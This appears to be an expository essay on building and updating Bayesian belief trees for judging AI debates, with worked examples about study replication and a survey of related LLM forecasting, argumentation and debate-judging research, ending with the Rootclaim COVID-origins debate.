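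The Forecasting Research Institute has the most carefully documented procedure for finding subclaims. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) for about an hour each. Their root claim was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a proximate cause. Each person named events that would change their estimate, and question writers turned these into 75 questions with definite answers. For example, a worry about AI systems taking over administration became a list of thresholds, such as AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

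McCaslin and colleagues decided which questions to keep by calculating each one's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change her credence in the root claim. A subclaim scores well only if she is unsure whether it is true and finding out would change that credence. An event that would greatly change her view but almost certainly won't happen scores badly.

Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the questions. By their ratings, the best question from the interviews would resolve about 6.3% of their uncertainty about the root claim on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = .025). These ratings measure how far the forecasters expected to change their minds, and nobody knows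 yet whether they will.

The procedure takes more than 20 interviews for one root claim, which is far too many for a debate that a developer wants to run thousands of times, so the debaters or another model would have to propose the claims. A forum post, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, similarly recommends that people take over someone else's decomposition and put their own probabilities on it, since correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one. A judge could do this with a debater's tree, but the debater would naturally propose subclaims that suit its own side.

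### Premises and signs

A subclaim can be a premise of the claim above it or a sign of it, and the arithmetic is quite different.

Suppose an argument has five premises and its conclusion follows if they are all true. A judge who gives each premise 0.9 might feel that the argument is strong. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

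If the premises are not independent, the probability that they are all true could be anything from 0.5 (the failures never coincide) to 0.9 (they always do). The conclusion may also be true for some other reason, so this probability is only a minimum for the conclusion. If the premises are independent and the conclusion would still be true half the time when a premise fails, its probability is about 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.80.

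The probability a judge calculates for an argument depends on how finely the argument is divided. If she gives each of five independent premises a probability of 0.9, their conjunction has a probability of 0.59. If the same argument is split into ten independent premises and she still gives each one 0.9, the conjunction falls to 0.35. Splitting the argument hasn't weakened it, so she should raise her credence in the smaller premises to about 0.95 each, which keeps the total near 0.59. A judge who gives 0.9 to anything that sounds plausible will reject any argument spelled out in enough detail.

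A sign is a subclaim that is more probable if the parent claim is true. Adding a sign to the tree doesn't change the credence in the root claim until the judge learns something about the sign, and a sign that turns out false counts against the root claim without refuting it. The same subclaim can be a premise of one claim and a sign of another. For example, "the data are sound" is a premise of "this study proves its conclusion" but only a sign of "the result will replicate", because an effect can be real even if the study that found it used bad data.

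### A worked example

In the following tree, the root claim, R, is that a study's result will replicate. The judge has no idea whether it will, so she starts by giving R a probability of 0.5. A is the claim that the study's data are sound, and B is the claim that its analysis is sound. Below B is B1, the claim that the effect survives a preregistered reanalysis, in which the analysts publish their plan before they look at the data.

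| Claim | Parent | Probability if the parent is true | Probability if the parent is false | Starting credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: the result will replicate | none | – | – | 0.50 |
| A: the data are sound | R | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B: the analysis is sound | R | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B1: the effect survives reanalysis | B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

The judge states the credence in R and the six conditional probabilities. The other credences follow from the law of total probability, which averages over the two possibilities for the parent:

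P(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

P(B) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

P(B1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The judge needs seven numbers to describe the whole tree. Four claims that may each be true or false have 16 combinations, and without further assumptions the judge would need 15 numbers to specify their probabilities.

### The independence assumptions

The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that A and B are independent given R. If the judge knew whether the result would replicate, learning that the data were sound would not change what she believed about the analysis. While she doesn't know, A and B are correlated through R, so her credence that both are true is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, slightly more than the 0.45 she would get by multiplying 0.75 by 0.60.

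The other assumption is that B1 depends on R only through B. If the analysis is sound, the effect has a 0.9 chance of surviving reanalysis whether or not it will replicate. This is debatable, because a real effect might well survive a good reanalysis even if the original analysis was poor. A judge who thinks so should link B1 to R directly.

Judea Pearl described trees of this kind in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* in 1982, when many AI researchers thought that practical systems had to depart from the rules of probability. In his trees, every claim below the root has exactly one parent, and each link carries a table of conditional probabilities, so only the root needs a prior. These restrictions allow new evidence anywhere in the tree to update every credence correctly in a single pass.

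Pearl also warned that independence usually fails given that a hypothesis is false. "The result will not replicate" covers both an honest but unlucky study and a faked one. If the study was faked, the data and the analysis are probably both bad, so A and B are no longer independent given that R is false. A claim in Pearl's trees can have more than two states, so the judge could replace R with three possibilities (it will replicate, it was a fluke, it was faked) and give probabilities for A and B under each.

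Flaws with a shared cause are harder to deal with. Suppose one technician collected the data and also wrote the analysis code. Given that the result will replicate, the chance in the tree that both the data and the analysis are flawed is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. But if every flaw in the data came from the technician's carelessness, and the same carelessness always spoiled the code, the chance would be 0.1. A judge using the tree would count the two flaws as separate evidence against replication, even though the second would add little to the first.

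To fix this, she could add a claim about the technician above both A and B. Each of them would then have two parents, and the tree would become a network. In *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, Kim and Pearl extended the method to cases like this, where one manifestation has several causes. But the judge would need to give a probability for A under each of the four combinations of true and false parents, and every further parent would double the number. McCaslin and colleagues had the same problem when they combined their four best questions without assuming independence. This produced sixteen combinations of answers, and they gave the task only to their superforecasters because it was so laborious.

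As a compromise, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, have a language model list many factors that bear on a question and then group the related ones. They group them because a longer list covers more situations but, they note, makes independence less believable. An intermediate claim sits between each group and the root, and every factor still has one parent. This works if the factors depend on the root only through the intermediate claim. It wouldn't work for the technician, because A and B each depend on R as well as on how careful the technician was.

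### Asking for the probabilities

The judge in the example stated how probable sound data would be if the result replicated. She might find it easier to state how probable replication is if the data are sound, which is what McCaslin and colleagues asked for. Either direction works, because Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. For A, the probability of replication is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 if the data are sound and 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 if they aren't.

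The probability of a hypothesis given a factor is different from the probability of the factor given the hypothesis, but confusing them can go unnoticed. Qiu and colleagues ask a model for the first and use it as a stand-in for the second. Applied to A, with R at 0.5, this would replace 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.6 and 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so the shortcut does no harm if the data prove sound. If the data prove unsound, the correct ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, but the shortcut gives 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, which lowers the probability of R far too little. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem because their simpler model counts only the factors that are present. A debate would also have to count claims that prove false, since refuting the other side's claims is a central part of debating.

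*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models can supply good numerical estimates by asking them to estimate population statistics and give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning brought no consistent improvement. Web search made already accurate models worse and helped the others modestly. The models were clearly useful on familiar topics but struggled with specialised health data, which is discouraging for the use of debate on questions at the edge of human knowledge.

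### Checking that the numbers fit together

Anyone can check whether the judge's probabilities are consistent, even if nobody knows the right probability for R. If she gives the conditional probabilities in the table and then, when asked directly, puts B at 0.8 instead of 0.60, at least one of her numbers has to change. McCaslin and colleagues built a simpler check into their survey. A credence in the root claim can't be lower than the credence in a subclaim multiplied by the credence in the root given that subclaim, because the product covers only the cases where both claims are true. When an answer broke this rule, the survey prompted the forecaster to revise it.

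In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran the fuller check on seven current models. Each model read some records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and answered questions in separate conversations so that it couldn't see its earlier answers. One question was about the probability of the main claim, and the others were about the probabilities needed to calculate it by the law of total probability. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did very well, with an average gap of less than 2 percentage points between the direct and calculated answers.

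Smaller models did much worse on claims made of premises. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. When a claim was true only if every subclaim was true and the evidence was described in words, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between, for example, a credence of 50% and one of 69%. On fault-diagnosis problems, also with verbal evidence, the gaps were only 0.075 and 0.11. So a developer who uses a small model as the judge has reason to prefer signs to premises where the subject allows it.

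In Potash's results, when the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts disagree, which is more accurate depends on the model. Where Gemini's answers disagreed badly, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was closer on average. A large gap is still a useful warning, because in every model the direct answer was, on average, at least twice as far from the truth when the gap was large as when it was small. Part of this is inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

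The wording of a question also affects how coherent a model's probabilities are. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence as the profit a bettor could make from a model's probabilities whatever the outcome. Adding an irrelevant headline to the prompt raised that profit significantly, and averaging several answers lowered it only modestly. Potash's results suggest why averaging has limits. GLM 5.3's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging would reduce them, but much of Gemini's inconsistency persisted across wordings.

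A developer could also ask the model all the questions in one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats this as a weaker test than asking in separate conversations, because the model can see its earlier answers and make the new ones match.

One way to make the probabilities coherent from the start is to derive them all from scores for every combination of true and false claims. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) does this to simulate people whom someone is trying to persuade. One model draws a graph of four beliefs that bear on a proposition. A second model scores all 32 true-or-false combinations of the beliefs and the proposition, and the researchers read the conditional probabilities off those scores. Probabilities derived this way can hardly contradict each other, but they can still be wrong if the model's scores are poor.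 Each new claim also doubles the number of combinations to score.

### Trees that an AI model fills in itself

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, used belief trees to detect false statements by AI models. The statement to be checked is the root claim. If it contains several facts, the model splits it into subclaims that together mean the same thing. Otherwise, the model writes statements that support or contradict it, or tries to correct it. The model then scores its confidence in the claims, and the method combines these scores into a probability that the root claim is true.

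Hou and colleagues corrected the model's confidence scores using statements whose truth they already knew. The model gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 65% of the true statements and 32% of the false ones. A score that high therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, which would raise a judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.67. Anyone with a set of settled claims could correct a debate judge's credences in the same way.

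The other numbers in these trees are crude. Every root claim starts at 0.5, so a claim containing six facts gets the same starting probability as a claim containing one. Hou and colleagues also set conditional probabilities to 0.5 wherever logic doesn't fix them at 0 or 1, so the trees can't represent one piece of support as stronger than another.

The trees did slightly better than simply asking the model. With GPT-3.5, on a set of scientific statements, they ranked a false statement as more suspect than a true one 79.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the model's own confidence. Corrected versions accounted for most of the gain, reaching 77.4% on their own. Trees that used only splitting managed 67.9%, and trees that used only supporting and contradicting statements managed 70.2%, both worse than using no tree. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the result may not hold for current models,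 but it shows that breaking a claim into parts can lose information. The method is also slow, because the number of claims grows exponentially with the number of layers.

In *Analytica*, Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026) put more effort into the claims at the bottom of the tree. A model divides a forecast into subclaims, and AI agents research the lowest ones by searching the web or writing and running code. Each parent's credence is a weighted sum of its children's credences plus a constant, and a model chooses the weights. On 736 economic, financial and political questions, accuracy rose by an average of 15.84% over the base models, and the best version was right 71.06% of the time. A user can change one claim and recalculate only the branches above it, which would help a judge see how much depends on a disputed point.

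A weighted sum is exact when a claim has one child. In the replication example, the credence in R is 0.2 + 0.4 × P(A), because R has probability 0.2 if A is false and 0.6 if A is true. When a claim has several children, a weighted sum can't represent two premises that support the claim only together. Cheng and colleagues also tried logical formulas, in which "A and B" has the value A × B. This handles joint premises but assumes they are independent.

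### Trees scored by support and attack

Some trees contain arguments for and against each claim and have no conditional probabilities. In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes supporting and attacking arguments, which may have supporting and attacking arguments of their own. A judge model gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1. It then compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive, and the results adjust the strengths.

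A fixed formula calculates each claim's strength from its starting value and the strengths of the claims directly below it. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength 0.6 and one attacker of strength 0.2. The supporter is stronger by 0.4, so the claim moves 0.4 of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.7. If the attacker were stronger by 0.4, the claim would fall to 0.3. Two supporters of strength 0.6 count as one of strength 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

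This is easier than eliciting conditional probabilities, and a person who disputes the verdict can see which argument to challenge. Wadhwa and colleagues treat the final score as a probability, but it doesn't follow from the evidence by Bayes' rule. Under that rule, an argument that a skilled debater could produce just as easily for a false claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the probability unchanged, but in ART it raises the score if the judge finds it persuasive. Repeating the same argument in other words also raises the score twice.

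The accuracy results are mixed. Wadhwa and colleagues turned medical, general-knowledge and common-misconception questions into claims, half of them true. Trees improved on direct answers for most of the smaller models when a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did the judging. That larger model did better still when it answered alone:

| Claims | Llama 3.3 70B asked directly | ART, one layer of arguments | ART, two layers |
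|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 76.0% | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| General knowledge | 81.0% | 75.8% | 58.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 81.6% | 79.4% | 63.0% |

Adding a second layer to the tree took away most of the accuracy above the 50% that guessing would give, even though it lets the judge hear replies to the arguments. The smaller models lost accuracy too. Depth alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because an earlier method called ArgLLM did about as well with two layers as with one. ArgLLM builds similar trees but scores each argument separately, without the contests. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow as they pass up the tree, and the contests may be adding more.

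## Updating the tree after each argument

In the replication tree from the last section, the judge starts with a credence of 0.50 in R, the claim that a study's result will replicate. The first debater argues for R and begins with B1, the claim that the effect survives a preregistered reanalysis. The debater presents the reanalysis, and the opponent accepts it as genuine. The judge then treats B1 as certain, ignoring for now that a debater arguing for R chose what to show her.

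B1 is two links below R, with B (the analysis is sound) in between. To find out what B1 says about R, the judge adds up the two ways it could have come about, through a sound analysis or an unsound one:

P(B1 | R) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

P(B1 | not R) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The likelihood ratio for R is 0.76 / 0.48 ≈ 1.58, so the odds of R rise from 1 to 1.58 and its credence from 0.50 to 0.61. For B the ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so its odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75 and its credence from 0.60 to 0.87. B1 is much better evidence for B than for R because a sound analysis is only a moderately good sign that a result will replicate.

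The credence in A (the data are sound) rises too, although nobody has mentioned the data. It is now 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.6 ≈ 0.78, up from 0.75.

The opponent then shows that the measuring instrument was faulty, and the judge accepts that A is false. The probability that the data are unsound is 0.1 if the result will replicate and 0.4 if it won't, a ratio of 0.25. The judge multiplies the odds of R by this ratio, which lowers them from 1.58 to about 0.40, a credence of 0.28.

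| Claim | Start | After B1 is established | After A is refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: the result will replicate | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| A: the data are sound | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0 |
| B: the analysis is sound | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| B1: the effect survives reanalysis | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |

If the opponent had spoken first, R would have gone from 0.50 to 0.20 and then to 0.28. The order of the arguments doesn't affect the final credences as long as the judge becomes certain of each point.

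### The general rule

The same method works for a tree of any size. Pearl's 1982 procedure passes a few numbers between each claim and its neighbours, in four steps.

1. Where evidence arrives, write down how probable it is if the claim is true and if the claim is false. For B, after the reanalysis, these are 0.9 and 0.2.
2. To pass the pair up a link, average it over the two possibilities for the lower claim, using the conditional probabilities on the link. This turns 0.9 and 0.2 at B into 0.76 and 0.48 at R.
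3. Where several branches meet, multiply their pairs together. R receives 0.76 and 0.48 from B's branch and 0.1 and 0.4 from A's. Together with the starting odds, these give the new credence.
4. To pass evidence down a link, work out the credence in the upper claim without the evidence that came up that same link. Use it to calculate a starting credence for the lower claim, then apply the lower claim's own evidence.

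In the last step, it is easy to forget to exclude the evidence from the branch being updated. Suppose the judge wants to know how the refutation of A affects B. Without the evidence from B's branch, her credence in R would be 0.20, so her credence in B starts at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. B1 multiplies the odds of B by 4.5, which raises her credence to 0.81. If she had used her actual credence in R, 0.28, she would have got 0.83, because the 0.28 already includes B1 and she would be counting B1 twice.

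This is also why each claim may have only one parent. Only one route then connects any two claims, so evidence can't reach a claim twice. If the careless technician from the last section were added as a parent of both A and B, evidence about the data would reach B by two routes, and passing numbers between neighbours could count it twice.

### When an argument falls short of proof

Opponents seldom prove that data are unsound. Suppose the argument about the instrument leaves the judge only 70% sure that A is false. Because she isn't certain, she needs Jeffrey conditionalisation, a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. She takes the credence she would have in R if she knew A was true and the credence she would have if she knew A was false, weights them by 30% and 70%, and adds the results.

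She already knows that R would be 0.28 if A were false. If A were true, the odds would be 1.58 × 0.9 / 0.6 ≈ 2.38, a credence of 0.70. So

new credence in R = 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.41.

A judge who treated the argument as proof would end up at 0.28, so mistaking a probable claim for a certain one causes a large error even in a tree this small.

The rule assumes that the argument bears on R only through A. If a former member of the laboratory testifies that the results were invented, the judge should lower her credence in A, but she should probably also think R is less likely than if the data were merely faulty. The 0.28 then no longer applies, and she needs to add a claim about fraud to the tree.

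The order of the arguments can now matter. Suppose the opponent speaks first and the judge becomes 70% sure that A is false. Her credence in R falls to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. When she then learns B1, her credence in R rises to 0.43, but it would have ended at 0.41 if she had learned B1 first. Her credence in A also rises, from 0.30 to 0.34, so she is no longer 70% sure that it is false.

The two results differ because "70% sure" describes the judge's belief after the argument, and her belief before it depended on who spoke first. When the opponent spoke second, A fell from 0.78 to 0.30, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 8.5 to 1 against A. When the opponent spoke first, A fell from 0.75 to 0.30, which takes a ratio of 7 to 1. If the judge had instead said that the argument was seven times as probable if A was false as if it was true, R would have ended at 0.43 in either order.

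The order of the arguments doesn't matter if the judge reports the strength of each one as a likelihood ratio, provided that the arguments are independent given the claims they address. It also doesn't matter if she becomes certain, or if neither argument would affect her credence in the claim that the other is about. Otherwise, the last credence she reports replaces the earlier ones. If she says 70% and then, after a reply, 50%, her credence in R will be the same as if she had only said 50%. That is right if the 50% is her view of everything so far, but wrong if she meant it to describe only the reply, so a developer has to tell her which to report. People probably find an overall credence easier to give, but likelihood ratios let a developer remove an argument or change the order and see how the result changes.

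### The same evidence twice

Suppose that, before anyone mentions A, the first debater restates B1 as "a statistician who committed to a plan in advance reached the same conclusion". This is the same reanalysis in new words. If the judge takes it for fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds of R by 1.58 again, which raises them to 2.51 and her credence to 0.71 instead of 0.61. Her credence will still be too high after the opponent refutes A, at 0.39 instead of 0.28.

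A pure repetition should get a likelihood ratio of 1. Once the judge knows that the effect survived reanalysis, she is equally likely to hear it again whether R is true or false.

In this case the judge can tell from the tree that a credence of 0.71 in R is too high. Even if she were certain that the analysis was sound, the odds of R would be 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, a credence of 0.67, and evidence about the analysis alone should not take her higher. She would not have this warning if she put the repeated claim under B as a second sign. B would then rise to 0.97 and R to 0.65, which is still too high but looks reasonable because it is below 0.67.

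Arguments often overlap without being identical. For instance, two teams might reanalyse the same data and share any faults in it. The judge then has to estimate how much more probable the second result is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the first result. This ratio will usually lie between 1 and the ratio she gave the first result.

### Arguments that change the tree

So far, every argument has been about a claim already in the tree. Suppose the opponent, having refuted A, argues that the researchers made up their data. The tree has no claim about fraud, and the judge can't conditionalise on a claim she never gave a probability. She has to revise the tree first, which is a different operation from learning something.

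She can use the three-way split from the last section, dividing the starting credence of 0.5 in "not R" into 0.4 for a fluke and 0.1 for a fake. A faked study never has sound data, so to keep the old average of 0.6 for studies that won't replicate, she gives sound data a probability of 0.75 if the result was a fluke. She assumes that people who invent data analyse it about as well as people whose results are flukes. Then she runs the earlier evidence through the new tree:

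| Possibility | Start | Unsound data | Reanalysis | Product | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will replicate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.038 | 0.28 |
| It was a fluke | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.36 |
| It was faked | 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.36 |

R is still at 0.28, because the judge has only described the same beliefs in more detail, but the evidence of fraud can now change it. If the opponent points to a pattern in the digits that is ten times as probable in a faked study as in either of the others, the judge's credence in fraud rises to 0.85 and R falls to 0.07.

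She might instead decide that her original 0.5 was too high because she had never considered fraud. If she starts again with 0.45 for replication, 0.45 for a fluke and 0.10 for a fake, and leaves the probability of sound data after a fluke at 0.6, R is 0.20 before she has heard any evidence of fraud. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which revision is better, because it only covers how credences change within a fixed set of possibilities.

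A debater who can't win on the evidence may still lower R by naming enough new ways for it to be false. The judge should therefore record revisions separately from evidence, so that a reader can see how much each changed R. She should also choose the new starting numbers as if the debate hadn't happened, which is hard after hearing it. With an AI judge, a developer could ask a fresh copy that hasn't seen the transcript to choose them.

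An argument can also attack a link. Suppose the opponent admits that the effect survived reanalysis but points out that the second team used the first team's cleaned-up data file, so even a poor analysis would probably have survived. Every claim keeps its truth value, but the judge raises the probability of B1 if B is false from 0.2 to, say, 0.6. The ratio of B1 for R falls from 1.58 to 0.84 / 0.72 ≈ 1.17, and with A refuted, R falls from 0.28 to 0.23.

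The judge must replace the old number and recalculate from the start. If she multiplied her current odds by a new ratio for "the link is weak", the exaggerated effect of B1 would remain in the total, and she would have to guess how much to take off. Alternatively, she could add the claim "the second team used independent data" as another parent of B1. Learning that the claim was false would then be ordinary conditionalisation. This method works well for objections she can foresee.

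### Systems that keep a record of belief

There doesn't seem to be a published system in which the judge of an AI debate holds a credence for every claim in a tree and updates them all by Bayes' rule. Research on debate is scattered, so one may exist, but each of the closest published works lacks some part of this.

Some judges hold a belief about only one claim. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a theoretical judge whose log-odds move by a set amount with each independent argument, so each argument multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. The theoretical judge in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) adds up log-likelihood ratios from the debaters' first answers and their messages. Carro and colleagues gave real AI judges a stated belief about the topic to revise, but whether such models revise it correctly is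 a separate question.

Other judges are shown a structure but don't maintain one. In Graph-Judge, one of the comparison procedures in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), a language model receives the arguments, the relations between them, an assessment of each and a prior for the proposed answer all at once, and then decides.

The most explicit records are of debaters' positions. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stores each debater's position on a single proposition outside the language model that writes the debater's messages. When the other side sends a message, a model splits it into separate arguments and marks each as for or against the proposition. Each argument also gets a strength *s* from 0 to 1. The program multiplies the odds of the proposition by 1 + *s* × *u* for each argument in favour and divides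 them by the same factor for each argument against. The experimenter sets *u*, which is called "uptake". The program then tells the language model what position to express.

Anyone can trace a change of position to the argument that caused it, but the size of the change isn't a likelihood ratio in the usual sense. In some of the experiments, a model trained on people's ratings of argument quality supplied the strengths, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings don't establish how far an argument should shift anyone's beliefs. With uptake at 1, the highest setting in their tests of the controls, even a perfect argument only doubles the odds. The refutation of A in the replication debate divides the odds by four, which is a larger change than any single argument could produce at that setting.

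The choice of uptake can decide the outcome. In 15-round debates on compulsory voting, agents running on GPT-4o-mini began strongly in favour, at about 0.97 if their position is read as a probability. They ended at about 0.91 with uptake at 0.2, and at about 0.26 with uptake at 1. Yang and colleagues built the program to simulate people who are more or less open to argument, and an adjustable setting is useful for that. If a judge is supposed to reach the right verdict, however, the value needs a justification beyond preference.

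In their experiments, splitting each message into separate reasons, about six on average, shrank the final gap between the two sides by 1.09 compared with storing it as one record, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2. Yang and colleagues note that they can't tell how much of this comes from the better structure and how much from the larger number of contributions. The number probably matters a lot, because at an uptake of 0.2, one argument of strength 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.16, while six of the same strength multiply them by 2.44. Under Bayes' rule, splitting an argument into pieces should not change its total effect.

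To avoid counting repeated arguments, the program compares each new argument with earlier ones on the same side. If two are close enough in meaning, only the stronger counts. When the researchers repeated equivalent evidence three or five times, the agent's position did not change. This shows that the mechanism works once it has detected a duplicate, but not how often it detects one. Similarity of meaning is also an unreliable sign of double counting. Two independent laboratories may report the same finding in nearly the same words, and a debater may draw two very different-sounding arguments from one flawed dataset.

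An earlier version of the program added each argument's contribution to a running total, but when a stronger duplicate replaced an argument, it didn't subtract the old contribution or add the new one. Anyone building a belief tree could make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues fixed the bug by recalculating the position from all the arguments that still count. A judge who revises a link or withdraws a claim needs to recalculate it the same way.

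They suggest, as a natural extension, keeping a record in which each argument updates the sub-issue it affects. They leave open how the sub-issues should combine into a position on the main question. One way to combine them is to use the conditional probabilities in a belief tree.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a debate system for subjects like free will, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Each debater keeps a graph in which definitions, assumptions and evidence support claims, and the claims support a thesis. Each item in the graph has a strength from 0 to 1. The debaters challenge particular items in each other's graphs, and an adjudicator, also a language model, scores each challenge and the reply to it.

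If the challenge scores higher than the reply by a set margin, the defender must weaken something in its graph. If the reply scores higher by that margin, the defender may strengthen its position. If neither does, the defender must add a note of the uncertainty. Debaters can also add and retract claims between rounds, so the system has a procedure for changing the graph's structure during a debate, which Bayes' rule lacks. However, the adjudicator rules on one exchange at a time and holds no beliefs of its own, so only the debaters keep a running record of credences.

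The strengths also follow different rules from probabilities. No claim can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. This limit is sensible for a claim that needs all its premises, but wrong for a claim supported by evidence that it could be true without. In the replication debate, a judge had a credence of 0.30 in A and 0.41 in R. If a debater in CHAL listed R as depending on A, the system would cap R at 0.30.

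The strength of the thesis is the average strength of its *n* claims multiplied by *n* / (*n* + 1). Three claims of strength 0.8 give 0.60, and nine give 0.72. Each debater tries to maximise this number, so it has a reason to add claims.

Giovannelli and Kent tested how the adjudicator's standards affect the result by running debates on free will between an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist". The Empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator scored only logic, or logic and ethics together, but the Supernaturalist came out ahead when it scored only ethics, even though the arguments were similar. Free will has no agreed answer, so nobody can say which adjudicator was right. A judge who is supposed to track the truth could therefore produce two records that look equally careful but reach opposite conclusions because of a setting outside the debate.

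### Two human judges who wrote down their odds

The best-documented case of explicit Bayesian judging comes from a debate between people. The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, which publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer who believed the virus had passed to people from animals, took the bet.

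Scott Alexander described the contest on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two sides agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, who has a background in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. Each received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. The contest had three sessions, in which each side argued for an hour and a half and then everyone spent three hours on questions. Both judges decided for Miller.

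Both judges included a probability calculation in their written decisions, but neither seems to have relied on it. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before he reached his calculation, and he doubted that the method was appropriate. He included it because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's at such length. Van Treuren reasoned intuitively, did the calculation separately, and was relieved that the results agreed. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because the intuition goes into the choice of numbers, where readers have trouble seeing it. The agreement is only a weak check, since he supplied the judgement for both methods.

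The argument over the numbers centred on the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, where the first confirmed cases appeared. Miller said that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, it could have surfaced anywhere in the city. About one resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so he put the probability that a leak would lead to a cluster there at 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that figures this extreme do not account for the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong.

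He had a point, and the size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Miller's reasoning is badly mistaken, and that the cluster would then have had a probability of 1 in 10. The overall probability is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. A small doubt about the link has made the evidence fifty times weaker. But nobody knows whether 5% is the right amount of doubt, and Alexander warns that someone who applies this kind of humility everywhere will end up unsure that the sun will rise.

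Wilf's deeper complaint was that only his side had adjusted its figures to allow for error. He said he could have put the chance that a striking feature of the virus arose naturally at 1 in a million, but used 1 in 20. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he argues that when the judges couldn't decide between the sides, they ended up with some average of the two, which favoured whoever had given the more extreme figures. Alexander notes that the judges deny having based their verdicts on the calculations alone. Still, any judge who copies ratios from the debaters would have this problem. She needs to ask both sides for figures on the same basis, or set them all herself.

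The debate also included an example of treating related evidence as independent. The furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme cuts. Miller argued that engineers had perhaps a 1 in 10 chance of choosing one odd detail of the site and a 1 in 20 chance of choosing another. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, which assumes the choices are independent. But scientists who make one unusual choice may well make a second for the same reason. Yuri Deigin, who argued part of Wilf's case, suggested that they might have wanted to imitate a natural virus. In a belief tree, that motive would be a new claim under "the virus leaked", with its own probability, and both details would go below it.

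On one slide, Miller multiplied about twenty such factors and got odds of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵. Alexander first treated this as half serious, then reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had convinced him it was entirely a joke at Rootclaim's expense.

The root claim, "laboratory leak", covers more than one hypothesis. A laboratory could leak a virus it had engineered or one it had only collected, and the same evidence can favour one and count against the other. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a later calculation by the economist Andrew Levin, who compared a leaked "chimera" virus with a natural virus from a wild mammal. That comparison leaves out the possibility that a laboratory leaked a natural virus. A judge who wants a credence in "laboratory leak" has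 to assign some prior probability to each version.

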